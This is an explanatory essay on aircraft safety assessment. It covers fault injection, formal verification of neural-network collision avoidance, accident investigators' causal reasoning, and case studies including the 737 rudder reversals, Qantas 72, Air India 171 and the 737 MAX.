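In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause faults in a system to see how it responds. They can cut a wire, disturb the power supply or expose a chip to radiation. In software, they can change a value in memory, delay a message or freeze a sensor reading. After each fault, they record whether the system carried on correctly, detected the fault, stopped, or produced a wrong output without warning. They also record how long detection took.

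Engineers have to add a second failure to reveal latent failures, as in the military failure-mode table. Suppose they flip 1,000 bits, one at a time, in the memory of the elevator's monitor and simulate a normal flight after each. A self-test detects 300 of the faults, and the other 700 have no visible effect. The engineers then repeat those 700 flights with a controller failure. The monitor gives its warning in 660 of them but not in the other 40, so the faults in those 40 flights are the latent failures.

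These results go into the failure-mode table. If all 300 detected faults would also have disabled the monitor, the self-test's diagnostic coverage is 300/340, or 88%. Since 4% of such memory faults create a latent failure, the latent failure rate is 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour if the faults occur once in a million hours. With checks every 1,000 hours, these latent failures add 2 × 10⁻⁵ to the average probability that the monitor is not working.

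Fault injection supplies only the 4%. The rate of one in a million hours has to come from elsewhere, such as in-service records of memory upsets caused by radiation. The 4% may be wrong if real faults differ from the injected ones, as when a damaged chip corrupts a whole block of memory instead of one bit.

In a neural network, engineers can corrupt the weights, the numbers that the network learned in training. The effect depends heavily on which bit changes. A weight of 0.5, stored in the usual 32-bit format, could become any of the following:

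| Bit that flips | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Last bit of the fraction | 0.50000006 |
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Even a large change to a weight can stay hidden if that weight matters only for unusual inputs. Engineers therefore have to run each corrupted network on many inputs, including rare ones, and count how often its answers become dangerous. They could test every single-bit flip in a network with 13,000 32-bit weights, which has 416,000 bits. A network with 138 million such weights has 4.4 billion bits, so they would have to test a sample of the flips.

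A corrupted weight, unlike a mistake learned in training, affects only one aircraft, and reloading the weights repairs it. The formula λT/2 therefore applies, where T is the time between checks of the stored weights. A checksum, a short number calculated from all the weights, can reveal a flipped bit within seconds, but not an error in the processor that multiplies the weights.

### Proofs about the ACAS Xu networks

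Formal verification tries to prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a stated range. Much of the research uses an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft that gives instructions to turn. Its designers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce a large table of instructions in a thousandth of the storage space.

One property researchers have tried to prove is that the network will command a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Testing could not cover every distance, angle and speed this includes. A verifier instead treats the network as a set of equations and searches for any input in the range for which the network does not command a turn. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property.

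Verifying these networks is difficult because each neuron, the simple unit they are made of, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The verifier may therefore have to consider two cases for each neuron. With 300 neurons, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a verifier that considers a neuron's two cases separately only when it has to, and that could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could.

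The Reluplex researchers used ten properties. Later work checked four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 questions. Some took days and a few never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition of an annual competition for verifiers, in which each tool had just under two minutes for each of the same 186 questions.

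Most current verifiers calculate the range of values each neuron can take and pass these ranges through the network. The resulting ranges are often too wide. If two neurons both output x, and x lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero, but a verifier that treats them separately can only place the difference between −1 and 1. The verifier can halve this error by splitting the range of x at 0.5 and analysing each half separately. It can keep splitting the ranges until it reaches an answer or runs out of time.

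The competition had thirteen tools and 30 sets of problems, up from 25 sets in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The largest network had 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The problems for that network concern small changes to a given image, in some cases to a single pixel, so a proof would cover a tiny part of the network's possible inputs.

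A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had earlier tried 60,000 questions about six much smaller image classifiers that their developers had trained to be easier to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, it failed to settle 5% of the questions overall and 14% of those about one classifier.

A proof also depends on the verifier, which is software and may have bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a right one, and it includes problems with known answers to catch faulty tools. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the computer running the network rounds every result. A proof about a network with its intended weights no longer applies after a bit flip changes one of them. One of the tools, NNV, can now analyze changes to the weights.

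Before proving anything about a camera-based system, researchers have to define which images are possible. One set of problems in the competition uses a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. A second network generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings. A proof covers every image the second network can generate, but it does not cover a snowy taxiway if that network never generates one.

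### Why a proved network can still allow a collision

The property about an aircraft straight ahead covers one advisory from one network. ACAS Xu issues a new advisory every second, and whether a collision occurs depends on the series of advisories and on how the aircraft moves between them. A network may satisfy the property by commanding a turn, but do so too late to prevent a collision.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and the moving aircraft together. They made the system's task easier by assuming perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed. They rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid, then worked backwards from every possible near-collision to see whether it could have begun with the aircraft a safe distance apart.

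The method usually found a near-collision in less than a minute, and the original networks failed in the same way when Bak and Tran replayed the encounter without rounding. In one case, the slower aircraft was already moving out of the path of a fast intruder approaching from behind, and the networks turned it back into that path. A collision avoidance system can therefore reduce the average number of collisions and still cause one that would not otherwise have happened.

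Bak and Tran then proved that no near-collision was possible if the aircraft carrying the system flew at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second (about 590 to 710 knots). The proof checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. It considers the aircraft's positions only once a second and applies to the version with rounded inputs, so a manufacturer could make better use of it by installing that version. At 964 feet per second, just below the speed range in the proof, the original networks allowed a near-collision.

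Bak and Tran simulated 150 million random encounters with the two aircraft always at the same altitude and found about 17 near-collisions per 1.5 million. In every near-collision, the aircraft with the system was flying at 452 feet per second or slower. The backward search found a near-collision at 882 feet per second, so random simulation alone might have led an engineer to conclude wrongly that faster aircraft were safe.

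### A probability, an example or a guarantee

| Method | What it gives | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Random simulation, importance sampling and splitting | A probability of failure | Realistic conditions, in the right proportions, and samples from every failure region |
| Adaptive stress testing | An example of a likely failure | A realistic simulator; finding nothing proves little |
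| Fault injection | The effects of chosen faults and the share that the system detects | Injected faults that resemble real ones |
| Formal verification | A guarantee for every input in a stated range | The right property, an accurate model and a correct verifier |

Only a probability can be compared directly with a limit such as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, but it is also the result most affected by errors in the simulated conditions. If severe gusts are three times as common as the engineers assumed, the landing system's failure rate from those gusts is three times their estimate, however many simulations they ran. An example of failure is still valid despite this mistake, and engineers can replay it and try to reproduce it on real equipment. A guarantee doesn't depend on how common gusts are, provided that the proof covers gusts of that strength.

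For the elevator, engineers could combine several of these methods. They could prove that the monitor's program gives a warning whenever the command and the motion disagree by more than a fixed amount, and inject faults to measure how often damaged hardware would prevent that warning. They could then simulate controller failures with a failed monitor to see how often the crew recovers. If crews recovered half the time, the accident rate would be half the fault tree's figure, provided the failures surprised pilots as much in the simulation as they would in flight.

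## How accident investigators weigh competing causes

Accident investigators have to work out which faults caused a known outcome, often when several explanations fit. Engineers who run a simulation instead choose the faults and see what happens. In aviation, investigators work under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which makes prevention the sole purpose of an investigation and leaves blame and compensation to the courts.

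### From wreckage to findings

Investigators first collect the evidence that won't last. Ice melts, witnesses talk to each other, and switching on a damaged computer can overwrite its memory. Investigators then synchronize the flight recorder, radar and radio recordings to build a timeline. Next they list possible explanations, often as a fault tree, and work out what evidence each would have left.

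If the aircraft with the controller and the monitor had crashed after its elevator moved the wrong way, part of the list might look like this:

| Explanation | What investigators would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The controller failed and the monitor was already dead | Normal airspeed readings, no warning on the voice recording, a monitor that fails on the test bench |
| Ice blocked the airspeed sensor that both units shared | Implausible airspeed readings before the dive, no warning, a monitor that works on the bench |
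| The warning sounded but the crew responded too late | A warning on the voice recording |

Normal airspeed readings and no recorded warning would leave only the first of these three explanations. Investigators would still have to show that the monitor had failed before the flight, because the impact could have broken it.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau thought that investigators in most organisations weighed competing causes largely by experience and intuition. *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* describes the more structured method the bureau adopted. For each key finding, the team fills in a table that lists every relevant piece of evidence, its strengths and weaknesses, and whether it supports or opposes the finding. The team must include contrary evidence and treat the finding as unproven until the evidence is sufficient.

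Each suspected factor then goes through up to three tests. In the test of existence, investigators ask whether the factor was present. They must avoid circular arguments, such as inferring poor training only from a pilot's lack of knowledge and the lack of knowledge only from the poor training. In the test of influence, they ask whether the factor affected the accident, its severity or another contributing factor. They consider the timing, other explanations and how much they would have to assume. A factor that passes both of these tests is a contributing factor.

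If investigators find that a factor existed but can't show that it had any influence, they apply the test of importance, asking whether it could still endanger future operations. A factor that passes this test can go in the report as an "other factor that increased risk". The ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* notes that such a factor may have contributed, because sometimes there isn't enough evidence to decide.

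To pass the first two tests, a factor needs a probability of about 66% or more, which the bureau calls "likely" or "probable". The bureau first chose 75%, but changed the figure to match the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's scale. Investigators are not allowed to write "unlikely" when they mean they don't know. The bureau had no cockpit voice recording from the Metro 23 airliner that crashed near Lockhart River in Queensland in 2005, so it made no finding that poor teamwork in the cockpit contributed, although many experts might have guessed that it did.

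### Probable cause and chains of influence

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) names a probable cause for each accident, meaning the events or conditions that most probably caused it. The NTSB judges each possible cause by its relation to the accident itself, while the Australian Transport Safety Bureau judges it by its relation to the next factor in the chain leading to the accident, which lets the bureau identify factors further back in that chain.

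In the bureau's example, a ship runs aground after its first mate, tired because of his shift roster, makes a mistake. If investigators are 67% confident that the roster caused the fatigue and 67% confident that the fatigue caused the mistake, the roster passes the test when its link is judged alone. But the chance that the roster led to the mistake could be as low as 0.67 × 0.67, or 45%. With a third link of the same strength, it could be 30%. An investigator who required the roster to have "more likely than not" caused the grounding would leave it out.

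The ATSB accepts this weakness because correcting a bad roster can prevent more accidents than correcting one tired sailor. AeroSafety World (2008) reported that Australia's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), objected to both the bureau's model and its standard of proof after the Lockhart River investigation. The bureau had found that limits in CASA's oversight contributed to its failure to detect problems in the airline's safety management. CASA's chief executive responded that he did not accept that CASA had caused the errors on the flight deck, but the bureau had not claimed that it had. CASA later argued that nobody could explain such a long chain accurately in a one-page media release. That criticism seems fair, because the public learns little from the label "contributing factor" without also being told what the factor contributed to.

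The American practice is easier to understand but also makes the finding more valuable in court. A RAND study from 2000, which ATSB quotes, reported that people on all sides of accident litigation called the NTSB's findings a "roadmap to liability". The study also found that "probable" had no fixed meaning. In prominent investigations, the board and the interested parties sometimes expected something close to proof beyond reasonable doubt.

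### Where "but for" fails

Both agencies rely on a counterfactual test, which counts a condition as a cause if the accident would not have happened without it. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a chapter in a University of Glasgow handbook, uses this kind of reasoning to separate causes from other circumstances of an incident.

Why-Because Analysis, which the computer scientist Peter Ladkin and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, applies the test one step at a time. The analyst starts with the accident and asks why it happened, then asks the same about each answer. One event goes beneath another only if the upper event would not have happened without it, in otherwise similar circumstances. For the elevator, the result might be:

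- The aircraft hits the ground
  - The elevator moved the wrong way
    - The controller broke down
  - The crew did not disconnect the controller in time
    - The monitor gave no warning
      - Its comparison circuit had burnt out
      - Nobody had tested it since
    - The aircraft was only 800 feet above the ground

The analyst also checks whether the causes under each event are together enough to produce it. The missing warning alone would not explain the crew's late response, because a crew at 30,000 feet would have had time to notice the dive and recover. The analyst therefore adds the low altitude to the graph. Unlike a fault tree, which shows every way an accident could happen, the graph shows only how this one happened. How far back the graph goes depends on the standard of proof. Ladkin requires near certainty at each step, and ATSB notes that this has limited how many organisational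 factors his analyses identify.

The counterfactual test gives the wrong answer when two latent faults are each sufficient to cause a failure. Suppose investigators find that a monitor stayed silent, and that its comparison circuit had burnt out and its power supply had also failed. If only one of these faults had been present, the monitor would still have been silent. The test therefore rules out both faults as causes, although together they fully explain the silence.

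Lawyers face the same difficulty when two hunters shoot the same person at the same moment. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test, which counts a condition as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of actual conditions sufficient for the result. The controller failure, the burnt-out circuit and the low altitude form one such set, and without the burnt-out circuit, the other two would not be sufficient for the crash. The burnt-out circuit is therefore a cause. The power failure is also a cause, because it is a necessary part of a second sufficient set.

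The test can also fail when one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. If a burst pipe drains the hydraulic fluid that moves the elevator, and a worn seal gives way two minutes later, the crew would have lost the elevator even without the burst. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl handle this by letting the analyst hold some facts fixed as they actually were. Here, the analyst can hold fixed that no fluid escaped through the seal, because none was left. The crew would then have kept the elevator if the pipe had not burst, so the burst counts as a cause, while the worn seal does not because removing it changes nothing. For the two monitor faults, an early version of their account counts each fault as a cause, and a later version counts the pair as the cause and each fault as part of it.

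These distinctions matter more to a court than to an airline, which has to repair both monitor faults and the seal whatever they are called. Investigators can use the Australian test of importance to report all of them.

### Combining evidence with odds

Investigators rarely have exact probabilities, but a calculation with invented ones can show how easily the evidence misleads. Suppose a rudder swung fully to one side before a crash, and the two possible causes are a jammed valve and a pilot pressing the pedal. Based on past accidents, investigators consider a jam a hundred times less likely, so the prior odds of a jam are 1:100.

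They then find a metal chip in the valve. They would expect this in 40% of crashes with a jam and 2% of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of 20. They also find scratches on the valve's sliding part, which they would expect in 50% of crashes with a jam and 1% of the others, a ratio of 50. If the findings are independent, the new odds are:

1/100 × 20 × 50 = 10, or 10:1 in favour of a jam

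That is a probability of 91%, well above the Australian standard. But the impact could have driven the chip into the valve and scratched it. If a chip leaves scratches in 25% of cases without a jam, the scratches multiply the odds by only 50/25, or 2. The odds become 1/100 × 20 × 2 = 0.4, making the jam the less likely explanation.

An unlisted cause does a different kind of damage. A disintegrating pump might shed metal into the valve and also make the rudder swing. If it was half as likely as a jam beforehand and would leave the same traces, it takes probability from the jam without affecting the comparison with the pilot:

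| Assumption | Odds of a jam against pilot input | Probability of a jam |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent findings | 10:1 | 91% |
| Scratches mostly follow from the chip | 2:5 | 29% |
| An unlisted pump failure, half as likely as a jam beforehand | 10:1 | 63% |
| Prior odds of 1:1,000 instead of 1:100 | 1:1 | 50% |

Investigators who had never thought of the pump would report 91%, and nothing in their calculation would reveal the mistake.

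### The Boeing 737 rudder accidents

On 3 March 1991, United Airlines Flight 585, a Boeing 737, was about to land at Colorado Springs when it rolled to the right and dived into the ground, killing all 25 people on board. The flight recorder stored only five kinds of data, which did not include the position of the rudder. In December 1992 the NTSB reported that it could not determine the cause, but that the most likely explanations were a fault in the flight controls or an unusually violent gust from the nearby mountains.

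USAir Flight 427 crashed near Pittsburgh on 8 September 1994, killing 132 people. The 737 had just flown through the wake of another airliner when it rolled to the left and dived. Its flight recorder stored 11 kinds of data, but not the positions of the rudder or the pedals. According to the NTSB, the aircraft was extremely fragmented. Investigators flew a 737 through another aircraft's wake, examined hardware from dozens of aircraft and used the recorded motion to calculate what the rudder must have done. They concluded that it had swung left as far as the hydraulic system could push it against the airflow.

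The dispute was about which pedal the pilot was pressing. He might have been startled by the wake and held the left pedal down, or he might have pressed the right pedal to correct the roll, only for the rudder to move the wrong way. Boeing argued that the evidence fitted a pilot's input and that nothing proved a malfunction.

The crew of Eastwind Airlines Flight 517 provided new evidence on 9 June 1996, when they survived a sudden yaw and roll to the right as their 737 approached Richmond, Virginia. The captain pressed the left rudder pedal, which felt stiff, and kept control. He was flying at about 250 knots, fast enough for the roll controls on the wings to overcome the rudder. Flight 427 had been flying at about 190 knots, a speed at which those controls could barely overcome it. The Eastwind aircraft also had a fault in its yaw damper, a device that makes small automatic rudder corrections,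 which complicated the evidence.

The suspected part was a valve, about as thick as a finger, that directed hydraulic fluid to move the rudder. It had two slides, one inside the other, so that the inner one could still work if the outer one stuck. A stuck outer slide could therefore go unnoticed in ordinary flying. Later in 1996, engineers chilled the control unit from Flight 427 to about −40°C and fed it hot hydraulic fluid, and the outer slide jammed. Boeing engineers studied the data and realised that the inner slide could then travel too far and send the fluid the wrong way, so that pressing the right pedal would move the rudder left.

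The test showed that a reversal was possible, but it used a harsher temperature shock than the flight had probably encountered. A newly made unit did not jam under the same conditions. The valve from the wreckage also had no marks from a jam. How much that counts against a jam depends on how often jams leave marks. If nine in ten did, an unmarked valve would cut the odds of a jam by 90%. If only one in ten did, it would cut them by 10%. The valve jammed in the laboratory without leaving clear marks, so the second case seems closer to the truth.

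The two explanations also implied different actions by the crew. Under the pilot-input theory, a pilot held the left pedal down for more than 20 seconds while the aircraft rolled left towards the ground. The NTSB said its analysis of the crew's performance did not support this (findings reproduced in FAA, 2022). On the voice recording, the first officer grunted as if straining, which fits a man pushing against a pedal that would not move. The board's computer simulations of all three flights also matched the recorded motion when they included a rudder reversal.

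NTSB's *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain* (1999) concluded that the rudder of Flight 427 most likely moved opposite to the pilots' command because the outer slide had jammed. The board did not establish what jammed the slide. The summary in accidents.app's *Aviation Accident Summaries* mentions tight clearances, temperature, particles in the fluid and "other unknown factors". In 2001 the board changed its finding on United 585 from undetermined to the same probable cause.

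The second finding depended largely on the other two flights, since the 1991 wreckage could not settle the question alone. Combining cases this way is reasonable, but the three simulations were not independent evidence. They used related methods to test the same idea, so a shared error would have affected them all. The strongest support came from different kinds of evidence: the valve tests, the captain who survived and the behaviour of the crew who died. Together they make a reversal the much better explanation, though the board could conclude only that it was "most likely".

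### Air India 171

On 12 June 2025, Air India Flight 171 crashed seconds after leaving Ahmedabad for London. The Boeing 787 hit a medical hostel, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 people on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) published a preliminary report in July 2025.

India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) had not published its final report on the Air India crash in Ahmedabad by the end of November 2026. The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026) reported that in July the government had promised the Supreme Court a draft by the first week of October. On 18 November the government's lawyer told the court that the investigation was in its final stages. Hindustan Times' *Air India crash probe at 'fag end', Centre tells Supreme Court* adds that other participating countries must be able to comment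 on the draft, which could take 30 to 60 days. Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026) reports that the final report has no publication date.

Just after take-off, the recorder registered the fuel control switches for the two engines going from "run" to "cutoff" about a second apart, and both engines lost power. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other said that he had not. The switches went back to "run" about ten seconds later, too late for the engines to recover. The AAIB's preliminary report does not identify which pilot asked the question or explain why the switches changed position.

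India TV News' *Pilot error or electronic failure?* (2026) reduces the question to two possibilities, but at least three are under discussion:

| Explanation | What people cite for it | What is missing from the published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot moved the switches, by mistake or deliberately | A pilot has to lift each switch over a stop to move it | Any finding that either pilot did so; one of them denied it |
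| The switches moved because their locks did not work | A 2018 FAA bulletin said some operators of Boeing 737s had found switches with the lock disengaged, and Air India had not done the recommended check | Any finding that the locks on this aircraft were faulty, or a reason for both switches to move within a second |
| An electrical fault cut off the fuel or changed the recorded signals | The timing of the emergency power supply and an earlier electrical fire | Any finding that connects either of these to the fuel cutoff |

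The Federation of Indian Pilots bases its argument on the timing of the ram air turbine, a small propeller that drops into the airflow to supply emergency power when a 787 loses its engines. According to Mint's *Air India AI 171 crash*, the federation says that the turbine began supplying hydraulic power about four seconds after the fuel interruption, but that power took about 18 seconds to arrive in simulator tests. If the turbine needs 18 seconds, something must have triggered it about 14 seconds before the fuel switches moved, while the aircraft was still on the runway. The flight recorder should then show a loss of power during the take-off run. The argument also assumes that the simulator reproduces the turbine's timing accurately and that both figures measure the same thing, though hydraulic and electrical power need not arrive together.

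In November 2026 the federation asked the AAIB to examine the aircraft's electrical history as well. NDTV's *अहमदाबाद क्रैश से 3 साल पहले ही जल गया था*, a report in Hindi, describes photographs and log entries from January 2022. As the aircraft descended towards Frankfurt, its crew received a warning about a main power line. They landed safely, and an engineer cleared the fault messages and signed the aircraft back into service. He then inspected the power panel and found a burnt switch and burnt wiring. Airline staff reportedly replaced the panel that year.

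In Australian terms, the photographs and log entries are good evidence for the existence of the damage in 2022, but they do not establish its influence, because nobody has shown that any damage remained three years later or how it could have stopped the fuel. Business Standard's *Ahmedabad plane crash* reports that the federation says it is not claiming the fire caused the crash.

The AAIB has transcribed the voice recording and carried out what Outlook India's *Air India Crash Probe 'At Fag End,' Centre Tells Supreme Court* calls a psychological autopsy, a study of a dead person's state of mind. This could make one explanation more or less plausible, but it can't show who or what moved a switch. The condition of the switches and the exact order of the recorded electrical events would be more direct evidence, but the public doesn't yet have enough information about either to choose between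 the explanations.

### Hindsight, interested parties and missing traces

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, as the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in experiments in the 1970s. The right response to a rudder reversal may look obvious to an investigator who has studied it for four years. Investigators can guard against this bias by reconstructing what the crew could see, hear and feel at each moment, and by testing pilots in a simulator without telling them what is coming. The NTSB concluded that the crew of Flight 427 could not have been expected to diagnose a reversal and work out how to recover in the time they had.

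Investigators also need help from people with a stake in the outcome. The manufacturer knows the valve best, but may have to pay if it failed. The NTSB lets manufacturers, airlines and unions help collect facts, but excludes them from its own analysis and lets them submit their conclusions in writing. In ALPA's *USAir 427*, the pilots' union argued that the 737's rudder system did not meet current safety rules, which would also help clear its members. In *NTSB concludes hearings on USAir 427 without concluding the obvious* (1995), the aviation lawyer Arthur Wolk was already certain that the valve was to blame, and he called the NTSB a "broken part" organisation that ignored anything without visible damage. The board later agreed about the valve, but in 1995 nobody had yet done the thermal test or heard from the Eastwind captain.

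The father of Flight 171's captain has asked India's Supreme Court for an independent investigation, alleging that AAIB officials implied his son had cut off the fuel. The government replies that international rules require a single investigating authority. The AAIB also says the law forbids it to disclose the cockpit recordings to any outside committee (Saxena, 2026, *‘In Final Stage…’, Centre To SC*). Withholding them protects the crew's privacy but prevents outsiders from checking the most contested evidence. The AAIB could meet part of the objection by publishing a detailed timeline of the electrical data with its final report.

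The lack of a physical trace is a bigger problem for software than for valves, because a program can give a wrong command without damaging the computer. The investigators of Qantas Flight 72 identified the faulty unit but did not find what triggered the fault. For a learned component, investigators may be able to replay the recorded inputs. If they can't, they can look for similar events in other aircraft and test whether the suspected fault would have left a trace.

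Regulators can act before investigators determine the cause of an accident. The NTSB sent the FAA 20 recommendations before it finished its report on Flight 427. In 1997, two years before the board named the probable cause, the FAA ordered airlines to install a redesigned valve.

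## Latent failures found by investigations of aircraft and industrial automation

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas Flight 72 pitched its nose down twice without a command from the pilots. The first dive threw people who were not wearing seat belts against the ceiling, and at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured. Engineers had written the rules in the flight control computers by hand, so investigators could work out step by step how wrong data had caused the dives, but they never found out what had made the data wrong.

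### Qantas Flight 72

A wing stalls if it meets the oncoming air at too steep an angle, so the A330's computers lower the nose when this angle of attack gets too high. They receive the angle from three air data units. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) describes how the computers combined the three values at the time:

1. Normally they compared all three values and used the average of units 1 and 2.
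2. If unit 1 or unit 2 suddenly differed from the others, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. After the 1.2 seconds, they accepted the next values from units 1 and 2 as valid.

This filter could handle a single spike or a unit that stayed wrong. But on this flight unit 1 produced many brief spikes, and one happened to be present 1.2 seconds after an earlier one had begun. The later spike gave an angle of 50.6° when the true angle was about 2°. The computers averaged the values from the two units, got about 26°, and moved the elevators to push the nose down.

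The unit's processor had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, so it could, for instance, send an altitude labelled as an angle of attack. It also marked the false values as valid. The pilots received a stream of warnings, but none included an instruction to switch off the unit's air data.

The ATSB knew of only three occurrences of this fault in more than 128 million hours of unit operation, or about one in 43 million hours. Two of the three involved the same unit. More than 8,000 units of this model were in service, so if all had been equally prone to the fault, the chance of at least two of the three occurrences involving the same unit would have been about one in 2,700. The ATSB concluded that this unit probably had a marginal hardware weakness. The average rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk on the aircraft that carried this unit.

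Some kind of event must also have triggered the weakness. The investigators examined these possibilities:

| Possible trigger | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Software error or corrupted software | Nothing unusual in the software of the affected units | Unlikely |
| Broken part, heat or vibration | Both affected units passed extensive tests | Unlikely |
| Interference from equipment on board | Tests of the unit and the aircraft revealed no problem | Unlikely |
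| Signals from a naval radio station | All three events happened in the same region, but the signals were far weaker than the unit could tolerate | Very unlikely |
| A high-energy particle hitting a chip | Such particles are always present at cruising altitude, and the affected units had no error correction in their processor modules | Not determined |

A particle can change a stored bit without leaving any damage. Particles would be unlikely to cause the same rare fault twice in one unit unless its chips were unusually sensitive. The investigators could not test the chips' sensitivity because they had no practical way to expose the units to radiation at a suitable laboratory.

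Northrop Grumman, which made the air data unit, had not included the data spikes in its FMEA. Airbus's safety analysis had considered a dive caused by a falsely high angle of attack, but had not identified this sequence as a possible cause. Airbus had introduced the weakness in the early 1990s, when it redesigned the filter to fix a problem found in flight tests.

The ATSB thought that engineers could probably have found the weakness by checking how the filter handled every type of input in each mode, especially during changes between modes. This would be hard for a whole flight control system but is more realistic for one small part. Engineers who tested the filter only with known failures of air data units would have missed the problem, because nobody yet knew that a unit could fail this way.

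The same unit had produced spikes on a flight in September 2006. The crew received false stall warnings for half an hour, but the elevators did not move. Mechanics later realigned the unit, tested it and found nothing wrong. Restarting the unit cleared the fault, so a test after a restart could not reveal it.

The A330 and the related A340 had flown more than 28 million hours with only one such accident, a rate of less than 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The bureau considered this acceptable for a hazardous condition, where the limit is 10⁻⁷, but Airbus still removed the 1.2-second step. With only one event, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, so the record does not confirm that the aircraft met that limit.

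### The JetBlue upset of October 2025

Radiation was again suspected as the cause after an Airbus A320 pitched down in smooth air on 30 October 2025, during JetBlue Flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports that the aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four cabin crew had minor injuries. According to AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025), a service report identified a faulty elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which mechanics replaced. The A320 has two of these computers, and one can take over the elevators if the other fails.

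The BEA, France's accident investigation agency, published a short notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, based on information from the American authorities. It describes an uncontrolled dive of four or five seconds, which the autopilot then corrected. The dive probably happened while control was switching from one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) to the other. If so, it resembles the Qantas accident, where the filter failed during a change between two modes.

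On 28 November 2025, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data needed by the flight controls of about 6,000 aircraft. EASA issued an emergency directive the same day, and airlines had to change the software or hardware before the aircraft could return to normal service. On most aircraft, they reinstalled an earlier version of the software.

Some experts doubted the solar explanation. Clive Dyer, who studies space weather at the University of Surrey, pointed out that solar radiation on 30 October had been unremarkable. He thought a cosmic ray from outside the solar system was a more likely cause. The difference matters to airlines because forecasters can warn of some solar storms, and a storm could affect many aircraft at once. Cosmic rays arrive all the time, so a vulnerable computer would be at risk on any day.

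Neither explanation fully accounts for the dive, because a flight control computer should detect or tolerate a corrupted bit. The return to earlier software suggests that the newer version had weaker protection. Engineers could test this by fault injection, but they might never prove that a particle hit this computer on 30 October.

The NTSB, which leads the investigation, published a preliminary report in January 2026. *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026) reproduces it under case number ENG26LA004. The board names a probable cause only at the end of an investigation, and until then the solar explanation is the manufacturer's, not an official finding. Airbus has not published its safety assessment of the newer software, so outsiders cannot tell whether the assessment covered a corrupted bit at this point in the program.

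### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's engineers considered the event that led to two crashes of the 737 MAX, but they underestimated the danger. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. On both flights, one sensor gave a falsely high angle of attack. In response, a program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

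The Boeing 737 MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. A fault tree for an unwanted MCAS command would have had a minimal cut set with one member, the failure of that sensor. Boeing had rated such a command major in normal flight, and aviation rules allow a single failure to cause a major condition. If Boeing had rated it catastrophic, the rules would not have allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor.

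Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would notice the movement within seconds, correct it with the trim switches on the control column, and cut off the stabiliser's motor if the problem continued. The company checked this in a simulator by making the stabiliser move. In September 2019 the NTSB pointed out that these tests had omitted the false sensor reading. On a real flight, that reading also caused conflicting airspeeds and altitudes and set off a stall warning that shook the control column. The simulator pilots had therefore faced a simpler emergency than the accident crews.

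Boeing also had evidence that pilots could be slow to respond. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and considered the result catastrophic.

MCAS could act again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing had assumed that repeated commands were no more dangerous than a single one, because the pilots would cancel each of them. The Lion Air captain cancelled more than twenty, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small.

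Indonesian investigators traced the false reading on the Lion Air flight to a replacement sensor that read about 21° too high. A repair shop in Florida had probably calibrated it wrongly. The mechanics who fitted the sensor were supposed to test it, but the investigators found no reliable record that they had. The same fault occurred on the previous flight, whose crew switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely. The crew did not report all the warnings they saw, and the aircraft flew again the next morning.

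An alert should have warned the pilots that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but it did not work on the Lion Air aircraft. Boeing had intended the alert to be standard, but a software error meant that it worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display. Boeing discovered the error in 2017 and decided to correct it in a later software update. The pilots had no way of knowing that the alert did not work. A working alert would not have stopped MCAS, but it might have helped the crews and mechanics identify the faulty sensor sooner.

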